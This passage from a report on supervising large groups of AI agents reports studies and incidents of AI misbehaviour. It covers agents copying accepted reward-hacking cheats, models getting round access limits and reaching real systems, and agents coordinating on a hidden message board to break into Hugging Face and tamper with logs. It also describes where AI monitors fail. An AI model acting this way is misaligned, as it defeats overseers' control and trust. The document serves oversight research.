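The horizons are also uncertain. For an earlier version of its measurements, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would barely affect how fast they are growing. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

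Success rates on real work are lower. In October, agents at OpenAI working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had at least doubled since March, although The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks had changed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and finds that those based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. Naam discusses the objection that some of that gap may come from researchers giving agents tasks that nobody could have completed.

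These rates affect how a supervisor should divide up the work. If agents succeed at 46% of three-hour tasks and 35% of six-hour tasks, and review takes a tenth of the time a human would need to do the task, an hour of review yields 4.6 hours of successful work from the shorter tasks and 3.5 from the longer ones. If both took equally long to review, the longer tasks would yield more. Supervisors therefore need to measure success rates and review times on their own work, much as Olsen and Wood had to measure fan-out separately in each maze.

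### Copies of one model can fail together

The fan-out formula ignores simultaneous failures, which are probably a bigger risk with AI agents than with drones. Even drones with the same software differ in their condition and surroundings, whereas copies of an AI model are identical and often have the same instructions and tools.

Nuclear engineers have long faced this problem. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) note in *GURU* that the main worry about several digital systems failing at once is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

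Suppose seven agents each have a 5% chance of needing a rescue in a given hour. If their failures are independent, four or more will need one in the same hour about once in 5,000 hours. If they all fail from the same cause, all seven will need one in the same hour about once in 20 hours. The average number of rescues is the same in both cases.

Real copies fall in between, because chance makes their outputs differ even on the same task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Its cyber safeguards were off during the tests, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But at that rate, a supervisor who watched a single run would have a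 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, even though in a fleet of seven agents there would be an 81% chance that at least one overstepped.

The shared fault can also lie outside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems without permission. In all four, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One company had built all the tests. Using a different AI model would not have corrected the misconfiguration.

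### Agents copy a cheat that others got away with

Bad habits can spread among AI agents that read one another's work, whereas one drone's poor flying does not usually make another drone fly worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

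The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in most experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
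| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

The timing of a warning therefore matters a great deal, because an honest agent's objection does little once the system has accepted a cheat. A message in the team's chat also reduced cheating, while a note in the record had little effect.

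Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six others. The cheating rate was 11% in the first round after one planted cheat and rose to 30% three rounds later. A supervisor who checks only the final results may therefore find dozens of versions of one mistake that an early check could have stopped.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

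The 94% figure does not apply to every model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating from 17% to 58% in another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. The experiments also used only programming problems that honest agents could not pass, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to copy.

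Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. That seems sensible, but neither it nor removing rejected cheats from the record has been tested.

### An agent may get round a limit instead of stopping

In Miller's delegation scheme, a drone that can't obey a limit must tell its supervisor. Its software also has few ways to get around the limit. An AI agent can write a new program or look for another route to the same data, so it may try to work around a limit.

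Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from tests and everyday work. Claude sometimes found a way to reach data that required a payment or an access code, or got around limits on its web-reading tool. In other cases it sent a sensitive form to a real website. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

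Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed more serious incidents in the summer on the company's own security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either fault could lead an agent to treat a supervisor's goal as a reason to ignore the supervisor's limits.

An important limit therefore has to be enforced by something the agent can't change. Grosvenor and colleagues call for "a check that can refuse an action" rather than an instruction to be careful. They work for MSBAI, which builds such checks, but Anthropic's examples support the point. Even an enforced limit can have gaps, so supervisors also need to look at what an agent did after software blocked it. An agent that tried six other ways to reach the same file is more worrying than one that reported the block and stopped.

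### Separate agents may start working together

The clearest case of unplanned teamwork comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done.

One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. That effort led to the break-in, which about 700 agents joined. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), but those on the board formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others.

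The swarms in DARPA's OFFSET programme also shared out work, but through a dispatcher that their developers had built and could watch. At OpenAI, the agents created the channel themselves. A supervisor who read one agent's log might have seen only a small, harmless-looking job. Reading everything would also have been impractical, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take 194 hours to read at ten seconds each.

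Supervisors of large groups therefore need to watch the traffic between agents as well as each agent's work, and to test whether agents that are supposed to be separate can reach one another. A single incident in a hacking test shows that agents can organise themselves like this, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

### Pausing, logging and replaying

Software agents also have advantages over drone fleets. A supervisor can pause an agent in the middle of a task, read what it did and start it again, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. Pausing is a strong safeguard while the agent works on a private copy of the files, but it can't undo an email or payment the agent has already sent.

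Logs can preserve every command an agent gave, whereas the OFFSET supervisor sometimes worked with vehicle positions at least half a minute old. Logs also let people look for a problem long after it happened. Anthropic's September assessment describes a search of about 481 million records of agents' work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

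An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, which dated from January and wasn't found until August. A complete log therefore doesn't guarantee timely discovery. Agents may also interfere with the log, as Greenblatt says some tried to do in the Hugging Face case, so it should be stored where they can't change it.

The ability to replay a situation is probably the greatest advantage of working with AI agents. Vaid could put 84 agents in the same situation, change one line and count how many behaved differently. Studies of fighter pilots had to rely on a dozen or so people. Because trials with agents are easy to repeat, they can also help a supervisor decide how much authority to grant. If an agent completes 300 realistic trials without a serious error, its rate of serious errors on such tasks is probably below 1%.

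That figure holds only if the trials resemble the real work, so they need to include other agents if the real work will. A company that tested Vaid's main model alone would have measured 7% cheating and might have used it in teams where the rate was 94%.

### AI systems as intermediate supervisors

At one minute each, the 9.2 million records that Claude reviewed would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work. An AI system that watches the agents and passes only doubtful cases to a person could let that person supervise many more agents. In the example with ten-minute reviews, if the system clears 80% of the runs, the person spends an average of two minutes on each run, and fan-out rises from seven to 31.

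The gain depends on what the watching system misses. With 31 agents, the supervisor's team completes about 240 runs in an eight-hour day. If 5% contain a serious fault and the watching system misses a tenth of those, about one faulty run a day goes through without a person seeing it.

Adding a second AI system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two systems that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same faults. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a second model often shares the first one's training and blind spots, and they prefer fixed rules and physical simulations as the final check. These checks work well for keeping aircraft apart, but nobody can write a formula that checks whether a research report draws the right conclusion.

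Encouragingly, Vaid's AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, even though it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. Agents that share a model don't have to share a blind spot when the rule is clear and the evidence is in the code. Judging open-ended work is harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

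When AI is used to watch AI, rejecting a cheat also may not stop other agents from copying it. In Vaid's experiment, a third of the agents that saw the cheat in the record cheated too. The watching system could also join the agents it watches, which is harder to rule out after the break-in at Hugging Face. Keeping the watching system off the agents' channels and running it on a different model would reduce that risk.

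Finally, a person still has to supervise the watching system, and may become as complacent about it as people did about RoboLeader. Someone should check a random sample of the runs it has cleared. In the example with 240 runs a day, 192 go through unread. A random ten of those would take 100 minutes to check and have only about a 5% chance of including the day's one missed fault. Over a month, though, the daily samples would give some idea of how often the watching system misses a fault.

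### Rules that survive

Each rule below follows from a cause that is also present with AI agents. "Tested on agents" means an experiment supports the rule, usually with one model or one kind of task. "Inferred from vehicles" means the cause seems the same, but the rule has not yet been tested with people supervising agents.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Set the number of agents by how long reviews take, and keep about 30% of the supervisor's time free | Inferred from vehicles |
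| Divide long jobs at points where someone can check a result | Inferred from vehicles |
| Extend trust one kind of task at a time | Inferred from vehicles |
| Make it possible to stop every agent at once, and practise doing it | Inferred from vehicles |
| Let software block clearly dangerous actions instead of relying on a person to refuse them | Tested on agents, by Anthropic |
| Warn the other agents about a cheat before the system accepts it | Tested on agents, by Vaid |
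| Begin a new task with a fresh agent and written notes | Tested on agents, by Vaid |
| Test agents in teams if they will work in teams | Tested on agents, by Vaid |

Following all of them has drawbacks. A fresh agent loses whatever the previous one learned but did not write down, and more checkpoints mean more interruptions. Supervisors could accept these drawbacks for work on payments or medical records, and skip most of the checkpoints when an agent is only tidying a private draft.
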